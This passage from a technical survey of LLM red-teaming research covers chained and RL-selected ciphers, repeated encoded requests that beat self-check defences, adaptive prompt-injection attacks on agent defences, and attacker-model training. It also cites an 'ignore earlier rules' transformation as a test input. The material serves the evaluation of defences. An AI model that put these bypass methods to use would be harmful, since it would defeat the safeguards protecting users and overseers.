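Huang also tried the twenty transformations one at a time and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. This did about as well as the 25 random chains, so chaining had no clear advantage at this budget. Chaining does give an attacker more to try, since the single transformations run out after twenty calls while thousands of chains remain. Huang stopped at 25 chains, so it is unknown whether more would keep finding new successes. The targets are all from 2024, and simple encodings now do much worse against some newer models.

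### Learning which transformation to try

*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) replaces random choice with reinforcement learning. It chooses among 21 ciphers and uses them to hide only the harmful words of a request. It applies one cipher at a time, so it searches a union of single ciphers rather than a set of chains, but a program could choose among chains in the same way.

The program keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the combination of target model and type of request and *a* is a cipher. It usually picks a cipher with a high value but sometimes tries others. A judge then turns the response into a reward *R*. A success earns 1, a relevant but vague answer 0.5, a refusal 0, and an answer based on a wrong decoding −1. The program updates the table with the standard rule

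*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* sets how far one result can move the value, and *γ* sets how much weight the program gives to the best value currently in the table for that target and type of request. The rewards distinguish refusals from decoding errors, which a judge reporting only success or failure would count as the same. A target model that refuses may have decoded the cipher correctly, but one that decodes it wrongly is unlikely to give a useful answer even if it doesn't refuse.

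The program also passes part of each reward to ciphers with a similar record, so it learns something about them without making extra calls. This would matter more for chains, because ordered pairs of 21 ciphers would fill 420 entries for each target and type of request instead of 21, and the program would have to learn about most pairs from the results of others.

Chen and colleagues compared the full method with simpler ways of choosing the next cipher, using HarmBench and two small open models from 2024:

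| How the program chooses | Falcon3-10B | InternLM2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| In a fixed order, based on earlier trials | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| By learning, starting from an empty table | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| By learning, starting from earlier trials and sharing rewards | 83.0% | 77.8% |

Learning with a head start gained 11 points over random choice on one model and 7 on the other. Random choice achieved most of the success, so the pool of ciphers and the surrounding prompt must contribute more than the learning does. On a second set of requests, scored partly on the quality of the answers, learning with a head start did slightly worse on Falcon3 than either a fixed order or learning from an empty table.

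Giving a search more transformations to choose from can also make it worse. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ranked nine ways of rewriting requests by how well each worked, then tested their evolutionary search with the best three, the best four and so on. The first two additions helped most, and five gave the best balance between small and large budgets. With eight, the share of requests that produced an answer with the highest harm grade fell to 80%. The researchers suggest that the weaker rewrites add noise or make the search less efficient. When the number of calls is fixed, each attempt that uses a weak rewrite leaves one fewer for a strong one.

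### Testing all 132 pairs

The experiments with random and learned choice show how often an attacker succeeds, but not whether two transformations work better together than alone. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Jailbreaking* by applying all 132 ordered pairs of twelve transformations to 520 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. For each transformation, a language model followed instructions for one kind of rewriting, such as paraphrasing, translation, role-play, adding stray symbols or setting the request in a story.

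The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. All three are old, and the experimenters chose them partly because they are not too strict. If a model blocks every weak transformation, an experiment can't show which ones interact. The results are better evidence of how transformations combine than of how vulnerable current models are.

Most of the transformations rarely succeeded alone. Their average success rate was 15% on GPT-3.5, 12% on DeepSeek and 7% on GPT-4. The exception was the fictional scene, which succeeded on 70%, 63% and 47% of requests respectively. Adding stray symbols succeeded on at most 0.4%.

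A pair had to pass two tests to count as a successful combination. The first was completeness, meaning that both transformations were still present in the final text. Bugnot and colleagues used a language model to check for traces of each transformation, and its judgments agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. Some pairs produced so few complete prompts that their success rates would have been unreliable, so they dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median, which was 134 of 520 for DeepSeek.

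The second test, validity, asks whether the chain does better than each of its parts:

ASR(*T*₁ then *T*₂) > max(ASR(*T*₁), ASR(*T*₂))

If role-play alone succeeds on 8% of requests and translation alone on 6%, chaining the two is an improvement only if the chain succeeds on more than 8%. A chain that succeeds on 7% would beat translation alone but do worse than role-play alone.

Only 5–14% of the 132 ordered pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the target model. No pair consistently outperformed its individual transformations across all three models.

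Many chains failed because one step kept the other from working. When the attacker added stray symbols first, the next rewrite usually left no complete prompts. A cipher followed by a paraphrase had a similar problem, since enciphered text is hard to reword. Persuasive arguments and false claims survived more often, because a later step can change the wording without removing the idea.

Other chains kept both transformations but still rarely succeeded. When the experimenters combined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with symbols, translation, a cipher or a paraphrase, both parts survived in 338 prompts on average, but the success rate was 0.76%.

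The fictional scene shows why a combination must be compared with each of its parts. Adding the scene after a weak transformation often raised the success rate far above that of the weak transformation alone, but the chain consistently did worse than the scene alone. The weak transformation made the scene less effective, yet a comparison with only the weak transformation would have made the combination look successful.

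The count of 7 to 18 could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the validity test accepts any improvement, however small, so some pairs may have passed by chance. The test also compares the chain's success rate on complete prompts with each part's rate on all 520, and the requests that still produce a complete prompt after two rewrites may be easier ones. The count could be too low because the experiment removed about half the pairs before testing validity, used only two steps, and never changed a chain in response to a refusal. An attacker who searches for combinations could find some that this experiment missed.

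### Wrapping a search around one transformation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, combined a transformation with repeated attempts rather than a second transformation. Their main target was a defence called SAGE, which adds instructions telling the model to check a request for harm before answering it. The model writes the check and the answer in a single response, so no separate filter makes the decision.

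The combined attack builds on two published attacks that SAGE resists. One encodes the request as a code-completion exercise, always in the same way. The other, best-of-N sampling, sends the request repeatedly with random changes to the characters. The combined attack sends the same encoded request up to 100 times, with no changes to the characters, and relies on variation in the target model's responses.

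The table gives the share of 100 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Target model with SAGE | Encoding, one call | Character changes, 100 calls | Encoding, 100 calls | Encoding, 100 calls, useful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

The last column counts only requests for which at least one answer gave operationally useful details, such as specific materials, quantities or an ordered procedure. Many other successful responses filled in the code exercise with generic text or restated the task. On Llama, more than half of all successful responses did this. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a defender should base plans on the 24% figure rather than the 67%.

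The combination reportedly did 9 to 68 times as well as the sum of its parts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the encoding alone was given one call and the combination 100. If every request had a 4.7% chance of success on each call, at least one of 100 independent calls would succeed for 99% of requests. A large increase from repetition is therefore not evidence that the encoding and the repetition reinforce each other. A better comparison is with sending the plain request 100 times, which succeeded against SAGE on only 7% of requests.

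To find out which part of an attack defeats which defence, the experimenters used a 2 × 2 design, in which they vary two factors separately and test the four combinations. One factor was whether they encoded the request as code. The other was whether the text stayed the same over the 100 calls or a model paraphrased the request afresh for each call. They ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, both with SAGE and with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. The results are the numbers of requests, out of 100, on which the attack succeeded at least once:

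| Form of the request | Text over the 100 calls | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Paraphrased | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded | Paraphrased | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Encoding had the larger effect against SAGE, raising the number of successes from 7 to 67 with the text held constant. Paraphrasing the encoded request added another 7, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from −2 to 16, so it may be due to chance. Against Llama Guard, paraphrasing had the larger effect. Successes with the encoded request rose from 13 to 57 when it was paraphrased, while encoding the paraphrases added only 5, with a 95% interval from −8 to 17.

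How each defence reaches its decision explains much of this. Llama Guard nearly always gives the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker gains little by resending a blocked request but gets a new verdict on each paraphrase. SAGE's check is part of the model's own output, which varies, so resending the same text produces a new check as well as a new answer. The attacker then mainly needs a form of the request that the model sometimes mishandles.

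A rough calculation from the table shows no sign that the two changes reinforced each other against Llama Guard. The plain request had 5 successes, encoding it added 8, and paraphrasing it added 47. If these effects simply added up, doing both would give 60 successes, and the actual result was 57. The same calculation is impossible for SAGE because the experimenters did not test plain paraphrases against it.

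The most effective kind of variation also depends on the classifier. Llama Guard let through at least one paraphrase for 86 of the 100 requests, and at least one version with altered characters for 53. WildGuard, another classifier, received the text after a standardising step and let through at least one paraphrase for 67 requests and at least one version with altered characters for 93. A tester who had tried only one kind of variation could have ranked these defences wrongly.

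These experiments used open models from 2024. On the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the combined attack succeeded against SAGE 22% of the time, or 6% if only useful answers count. The experimenters found and corrected a mistake in their first version of the encoding, which lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 67% to about 60%. This change is small compared with the encoding's 60-point effect.

### Taking one part away

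Another way to study a combination is to remove its parts one at a time. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, did this with an attack of their own, called ReCode, on newer commercial models. An attacker model first rewrites the request in milder language. The program then makes random changes to the characters and nests the result inside a structure that looks like code. The attack had up to 20 target calls for each of 100 requests:

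| Version of the attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| Without character changes | 63% | 77% | 38% |
| Without nesting | 49% | 70% | 57% |
| Nesting of the original request, without rewriting | 5% | 12% | 4% |

Removing the nesting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 85% to 49%, but raised it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46% to 57%. He et al. suggest that Claude is more sensitive to recognisable code-style jailbreaks. The target model receives every part of a chain at once, and a part that helps against one model can reveal the attack to another. Removing a part can therefore raise the success rate, whereas removing a member of a union can help only by saving calls for something else.

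The 36-point drop on GPT-5 is more certain than the 11-point rise on Claude. With 100 requests, and treating the two runs as independent, the drop is about six standard errors, so chance can't reasonably explain it. The rise is only about one and a half standard errors. Claude's answers also scored higher for harmfulness without the nesting, but that score comes from the same run, so it adds little independent support.

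The bottom row suggests that rewriting matters most, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The version without rewriting also left out the character changes, and it had only five fixed candidates for each request, while the others could make 20 attempts. Even so, success rates of 4% to 12% are low for five attempts, so this kind of encoding now achieves little against these models on its own.

A tester who tuned the attack on GPT-5 would keep all three parts and then measure 46% on Claude, where a simpler version might reach 57%. To avoid such an underestimate, the tester has to choose the combination separately for each target model.

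### Why the best chain needs a second test

The more chains a tester tries, the more likely the best result is partly due to chance. Suppose that all 132 ordered pairs have the same true success rate of 10%, and that a tester tries each one on 100 requests. By chance, some will score 7% and others 13%, and the best will typically score about 18%. Under the same assumptions, the best of 1,320 ordered triples will typically score about 21%. On fresh requests, either winner's expected success rate would still be 10%.

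This can make chains look better than single transformations when they are not. If twelve single transformations also have a true rate of 10%, the best of them will typically score about 15%. The best pair would then score higher, at 18%, only because there are more pairs than single transformations, even though chaining had no effect. These figures assume that the results for different chains are independent. In practice the chains share the same requests, which usually makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

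To avoid this, the tester should split the requests before starting, use one part to choose a chain and fix its order and settings, and then measure the chain on the other part. Single transformations should be chosen and measured the same way, with the same number of target calls. Bugnot and colleagues identified and measured their successful pairs on the same 520 requests, so someone would need to repeat the test on new requests to find out how many of the 7 to 18 pairs succeed again.

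Running the same requests again is a weaker check, because it shows how much the result depends on randomness in the model's answers but not whether the chain happens to suit those particular requests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack on SAGE with a different random seed, the success rate rose from 67% to 69% on Llama-3.1-8B, stayed at 22% on Qwen, and fell from 15% to 8% on Gemma. The first Gemma run had only 22 successful responses out of 10,000, so the number of different requests that succeeded depended largely on chance.

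The best configuration can beat the average by a wide margin for reasons other than luck. In the bijection experiment of Maple and colleagues, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral-7B, against an average of 16%. A very similar configuration reached 80%, which would be unlikely if the best result were only luck. They recommend reporting the best result alongside the average, which roughly indicates what an attacker would achieve without tuning, and the union, which is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

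If a chain of transformations ranked first because it confused the judge, it will keep confusing that judge on new requests. The second test therefore needs a separate judge, as other searches do. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than just the judge's accuracy on single answers.

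## How much do fixed test suites miss?

A fixed suite avoids choosing a winner by luck, because the tester writes every input before seeing any results. But it covers only the attacks on its list, and a defence that blocks them all may still fail against someone who rewrites the blocked ones. Researchers estimate what a suite misses by comparing its attack success rate with the rate an adaptive attacker achieves against the same defence. The difference is often large, though part of it can come from the suite being old rather than fixed.

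### Twelve published defences

The best-known comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025. Nasr and colleagues set out to break twelve defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences fall into four classes:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model may treat as instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that an optimiser has chosen to prevent harmful answers.
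- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are separate detectors that block suspicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

There were also four attack methods: a gradient attack, plus the trained attacker model, the evolutionary search and the human competition described earlier. The search and the human participants attacked eight of the defences, and the other two methods attacked the rest. The trained attacker model, which received the methods section of each defence's paper, succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and on 98% against RPO.

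Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with fixed attack templates. In it, a model with tools such as email and a calendar carries out a user's task while reading material that contains planted instructions. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Against the two prompting defences for injection, the fixed template succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

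The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look better than it was. It comes from a test in which Spotlighting protected the MetaSecAlign model, and the template succeeded against that model only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. Results for two ordinary commercial models from 2025 show more clearly what each defence added:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
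|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one, whereas the search could, at least roughly. PIGuard was the most resistant detector on Gemini, but it also blocked a lot of harmless material, and Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

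### What the attacker gains from knowing the defence

MELON's results show separately how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence and from repeatedly revising the attack. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's task and once with an instruction only to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as coming from planted text and blocks it.

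On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed template got past MELON in 23% of cases. The search reached 76% without any information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full information about MELON, it soon produced injections that behaved differently depending on the task, and success rose to 95%. So 53 of the 72 percentage points gained over the template required no information about the defence.

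The 53 points include the benefits of both making many attempts and using feedback, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The 19 points are about three and a half standard errors if each search covered the 80 AgentDojo scenarios in the study. That calculation excludes the variation between search runs, which Nasr and colleagues describe as high.

### Limits of the twelve-defence test

These results show that a determined attacker can break each of the twelve defences, but they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they kept each defence's original benchmark where they could. A 100% success rate on harmful requests therefore isn't comparable to a 71% rate on planted instructions. The attackers also had ample computing power, so a defence that failed may still take a lot of computation to break.

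The search results can also understate how many scenarios can be broken. The competition's participants together broke every scenario that the search also attempted, including nearly a third that the search failed to break.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising type of defence, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the model decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted material. They excluded these systems because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. The twelve failures are therefore not evidence that every kind of defence fails.

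### Old templates, new templates and feedback

A fixed suite can miss attacks because it never reacts to the target, or because it is old and defenders have prepared for it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that partly separates these causes. Their firewall, the Sanitizer, uses a language model to rewrite everything a tool returns, removing suspected instructions before the agent sees it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, it cut the fixed attack's success rate from 58% to zero.

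They then attacked the Sanitizer and an earlier defence, PromptArmor, in three stages. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven new templates that disguise the injection as harmless background data. In the third, a language model that knew the defence revised its injections over ten rounds of feedback. Each stage attacked only the cases that had survived the previous one, all from AgentDojo's set of tasks on the messaging service Slack:

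| Stage | PromptArmor, added successes | Sanitizer, added successes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven new templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

New fixed templates, which use no feedback, succeeded in most of the cases where the old attack had failed against PromptArmor. The adaptive attacker added little there, partly because few cases remained. It succeeded in one in eight of the remaining cases (3.5 of 28 percentage points), compared with one in five against the Sanitizer. The new templates weren't entirely independent of the defences, since their designers wrote them to deceive detectors that look for instructions. They also gave the attacker seven tries at each case.

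A November 2026 test of web agents shows a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built web pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in prompts or security checks but lead to a malicious page or download. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by typing into a fake login form. The team tested browser-use agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot.

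The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the wording and appearance of a page, with feedback after each round. Zhang and colleagues then tested the chosen page in three new runs, so a single lucky result during the search did not count as a success.

Averaged over the defences, adaptation raised the success rate from 81% to 92% for browser-use agents and from 78% to 92% for computer-use agents. Most of the defences had already failed against the new fixed pages, which left the adaptive attacker little to gain. The large increases came from four of the 21 combinations of defence and agent:

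| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adaptive pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD (defensive examples in the prompt) | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on how visually complex a page was, and the fixed test pages were plain, so its good result on them had little to do with recognising attacks. The adaptive attacker could see the measured values and change the background. On an older set of pages with openly malicious text, several defences had reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. Testing on new pages revealed most of the weak defences, but SnapGuard's weakness appeared only under adaptive attack.

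### The size of the gap depends on the attacker

PIGuard blocked the fixed AgentDojo attack completely in two separate studies, but adaptive attacks against it succeeded at very different rates. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, reached 28% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The studies used different models, tasks and attackers. The search by Nasr and colleagues had hundreds of queries and access to the detector's confidence scores, while AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds and received only each injection's success rate.

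AutoDojo sometimes had a lower success rate than the fixed attack because its rules required the new injection to differ from all the ones it started with, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would use the old one, so a tester who has both results should count a case as broken if either attack succeeds.

The choice of test cases also affects the gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged each defence's worst result in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average rose from 22% under fixed attacks to 42% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. But to save cost, they ran the adaptive attacks on only a "vulnerable subset" of 40 cases, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, part of the gap comes from the selection.

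Some defences show almost no gap between fixed and adaptive tests. AutoDojo's attacker made little progress against CaMeL and a similar system called ROPE, which both track where each piece of data came from and restrict what untrusted data can influence. Rewording an injection doesn't change where it came from. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the model's output. These defences also have drawbacks. CaMeL, for example, reduced ordinary task performance the most on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested.

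### When a fixed suite picks the wrong defence

A gap would matter less for choosing between defences if it were the same for all of them, since the ranking would stay the same. Bayoumi and colleagues compared three defences on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt for each request and then with an attacker allowed ten attempts. The self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and the layered defence combines both prompt changes with a check on the answer:

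| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Spotlighting scored one point better than the self-reminder against the fixed prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten attempts, Spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. Someone who chose between them using the fixed results could have picked the much weaker defence. The layered defence ranked first in every column, so the fixed suite identified the best option, although it greatly overstated the protection on Qwen.

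The attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, within seven points in every setting, so the increase came from later attempts. The earlier experiment with hidden replies found that most of that increase on Qwen did not depend on reading the responses. A fixed suite can therefore underestimate how often an attacker succeeds simply because it tries each request only once.

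Fixed suites also stop being useful for testing defences once undefended models refuse almost every request in them. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests, but abandoned both for this reason. The success rates against undefended models were 0.7% and 2.2%, which left little room for a defence to show an improvement.

A badly built suite can also overstate how often attacks succeed. Agent Security Bench, another test of agents with tools, adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent will use, even if the agent did not select them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 74% to 9%.

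### What fixed suites are still good for

A high attack success rate on a fixed suite is informative even when a low one isn't. If known attacks get past a defence, the tester doesn't need to spend weeks inventing new ones. Most of the web-agent defences could have been rejected using known attacks alone.

Fixed suites also take less time and computation. Bayoumi and colleagues needed one response per request in the fixed test and up to ten in the adaptive one, plus the computation for the attacker model and the judge. An adaptive attack took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, and the eight full runs took 165 hours. A developer can't easily repeat that after every small change, but could run a few hundred fixed prompts each night.

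Rerunning the same suite works as a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. If a new version of a filter lets through an attack that the old version blocked, the developer knows which input to investigate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows why each release needs testing. A one-shot persuasion attack, the cheapest type in the study, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against the point release that followed. The second rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a full tree search against the same model. The study still found a large gap between adaptive and static attacks overall, so a static test that finds no regression does not rule one out.

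Finally, a fixed suite gives every model the same inputs. An adaptive attacker sends different text to each model, and its results vary by chance between runs. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack with a new random seed, the totals stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome. With a fixed suite, a tester can compare two models on each input and examine only the inputs where they differ, although each model's answer to the same input may still vary between runs.

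Testers can save the attacks that an adaptive search finds and reuse them as a fixed suite, but how well this works depends on the setting. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. The adapted web pages of Zhang and colleagues transferred far better, with average success rates of 84% to 95% on two other models, though the original pages were already effective before adaptation. Saved attacks are useful for checking that a developer has fixed a known weakness, but a low success rate on a different model may only mean that the attacks are specific to the model they were found on.

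### An attempt at a standard adaptive attack

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several attacks on image classifiers that need no tuning into AutoAttack, a package that anyone proposing a defence could run. It is a compromise between using a fixed suite and designing a new attack for every defence. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) propose an equivalent for jailbreaks, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*.

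IHO trains an attacker model from the target's responses. The attacker model is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It proposes prompts for a harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The program pairs a prompt that scored high, *p*⁺, with one that scored low, *p*⁻, and adjusts the attacker model to reduce

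loss = −ln *σ*(*β* [ln(*π*(*p*⁺)/*π*₀(*p*⁺)) − ln(*π*(*p*⁻)/*π*₀(*p*⁻))])

Here *π* is the probability that the attacker model now assigns to a prompt, and *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the attacker model stays to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the better prompt becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The improved attacker model then writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

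Limbach and colleagues call this attack "adapting" and reserve "adaptive" for attacks that people design against a particular defence. In the terms used earlier, IHO's training is response-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. The finished attacker model can also write prompts for new requests without seeing any responses to them. Used that way, it performs a form of best-of-N sampling from a distribution shaped by earlier responses.

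On 40 requests not used in training, with up to 512 responses for each, IHO succeeded on 72% against Circuit Breakers, while the best of seven other attacks succeeded on 25%. With an added detector, the figures were 57% and 20%. Against two other specially trained versions of Llama, IHO led by only about three requests out of 40. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against Circuit Breakers with an attacker that had read about the defence. They used different requests and a different judge, but the comparison suggests that a standard attack can miss some weaknesses.

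IHO also worked against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider runs an undisclosed filter. An attacker model trained on GLM succeeded on 85% of requests and one trained only on Qwen2.5-32B on 92.5%, compared with 27.5% for the best alternative. The two IHO results differ by three requests, so there is no sign that training on GLM helped. Limbach and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments even though they had a research grant for such testing, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

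Because IHO trains on a judge's scores, it may learn to exploit the judge. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of the answers that the judge had marked as harmful, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The judge turned out to overstate success rates by as much as 213%. To correct for this, Limbach and colleagues estimated the share *p* of flagged answers that were really harmful. A request with *K* flagged answers then counts as

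1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

of a success. With *p* = 0.3 and *K* = 5, for example, it counts as 0.83. The correction lowered the results, especially against Circuit Breakers, but IHO stayed well ahead of the untrained attacker it started from. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they cluster on certain requests, the corrected rates are still too high.

### Training a defence against the standard attack

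Once an attack becomes standard, defenders can train on the prompts it produces. A tester who keeps reusing the same trained attacker model may therefore be testing with prompts similar to ones the defender has already seen. Retraining the attacker on each new defence avoids this, because the attacker can then search for prompts that the defence still misses. Limbach and colleagues found that attacker models trained on weakly protected targets did poorly against well-protected ones, and recommend retraining in such cases.

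He and colleagues tested whether training a model against a single adaptive attacker protects it from other attacks. They trained Qwen3-4B on injections from RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of those injections followed two patterns, because the attacker kept repeating whatever worked. The training reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33% to 20%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 26% to 31%. The success rate of a different adaptive attack, a genetic search, fell from 57.5% to 40%, but that test had only 40 cases, so the drop could be due to chance. They present this as a failure to generalise, though the averages suggest that the defence gained some general protection.

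A defence can also block a known attack by flagging too many harmless inputs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a web-page detector called WARD on their attack pages, the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to zero. False alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for computer-use agents and to 77% for browser-use agents. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Results against a standard attack therefore need to include the false-alarm rate.

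Training against a more varied attacker has worked better. He and colleagues rewarded their attacker model for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, and the resulting defence kept the success rates of six adaptive attacks below 10%. *CoDeL* (2026) trains its defence alongside an attacker that changes as the defence improves. AutoDojo's attacker later succeeded against this defence 8% of the time, compared with 19% against the next best defence. CoDeL trained on AgentDojo, which AutoDojo also uses, so this result shows resistance to new attacks in an environment the defence had already trained in.

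A standard attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes a test with PISmith, a published attack that trains on its own successes. Against most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so its reward stayed at zero and it had nothing to learn from. The experimenters did not count these runs as evidence of robustness. Running the same attack on the undefended model would help to show whether the attack works at all. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

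Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat any automated attack as a target to beat. They consider surviving one necessary but not sufficient for a claim of robustness. They also advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand, since designers often know best where those defences are weak.

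## How does the chance of success grow with repeated attempts?

The hidden-reply experiment of Bayoumi and colleagues suggests that much of the gap between a fixed suite and an adaptive attacker comes from trying each request more than once. Best-of-N sampling is therefore the baseline for any attack that uses feedback. Reading the responses helps an attacker only if the attack beats best-of-N sampling with the same number of target calls.

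This comparison uses ASR@B, the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within *B* calls to the target model. Best-of-N sampling makes one call for each candidate, so its success rate after *N* candidates is ASR@N. ASR@1 is the success rate of a single call.

### One request and many requests

Suppose that each call for one request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* calls fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

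1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 calls, 63% after 100 and over 99.99% after 1,000. Each further call multiplies the chance that every call has failed by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

A test has many requests, and some are much harder to break than others. With *K* requests, where request *i* has success rate *p*ᵢ,

ASR@N = (1/*K*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*]

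Here are three invented sets of requests with the same average success rate per call:

| Success rates in the set | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.02 for half, 0 for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1 for one in ten, 0 for the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who made one call per request could not tell these sets apart. For a given average success rate, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same rate. When the rates differ, many of the successes are repeat successes on easy requests that the attacker has already broken, which don't raise ASR@N.

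### Estimating the curve from stored responses

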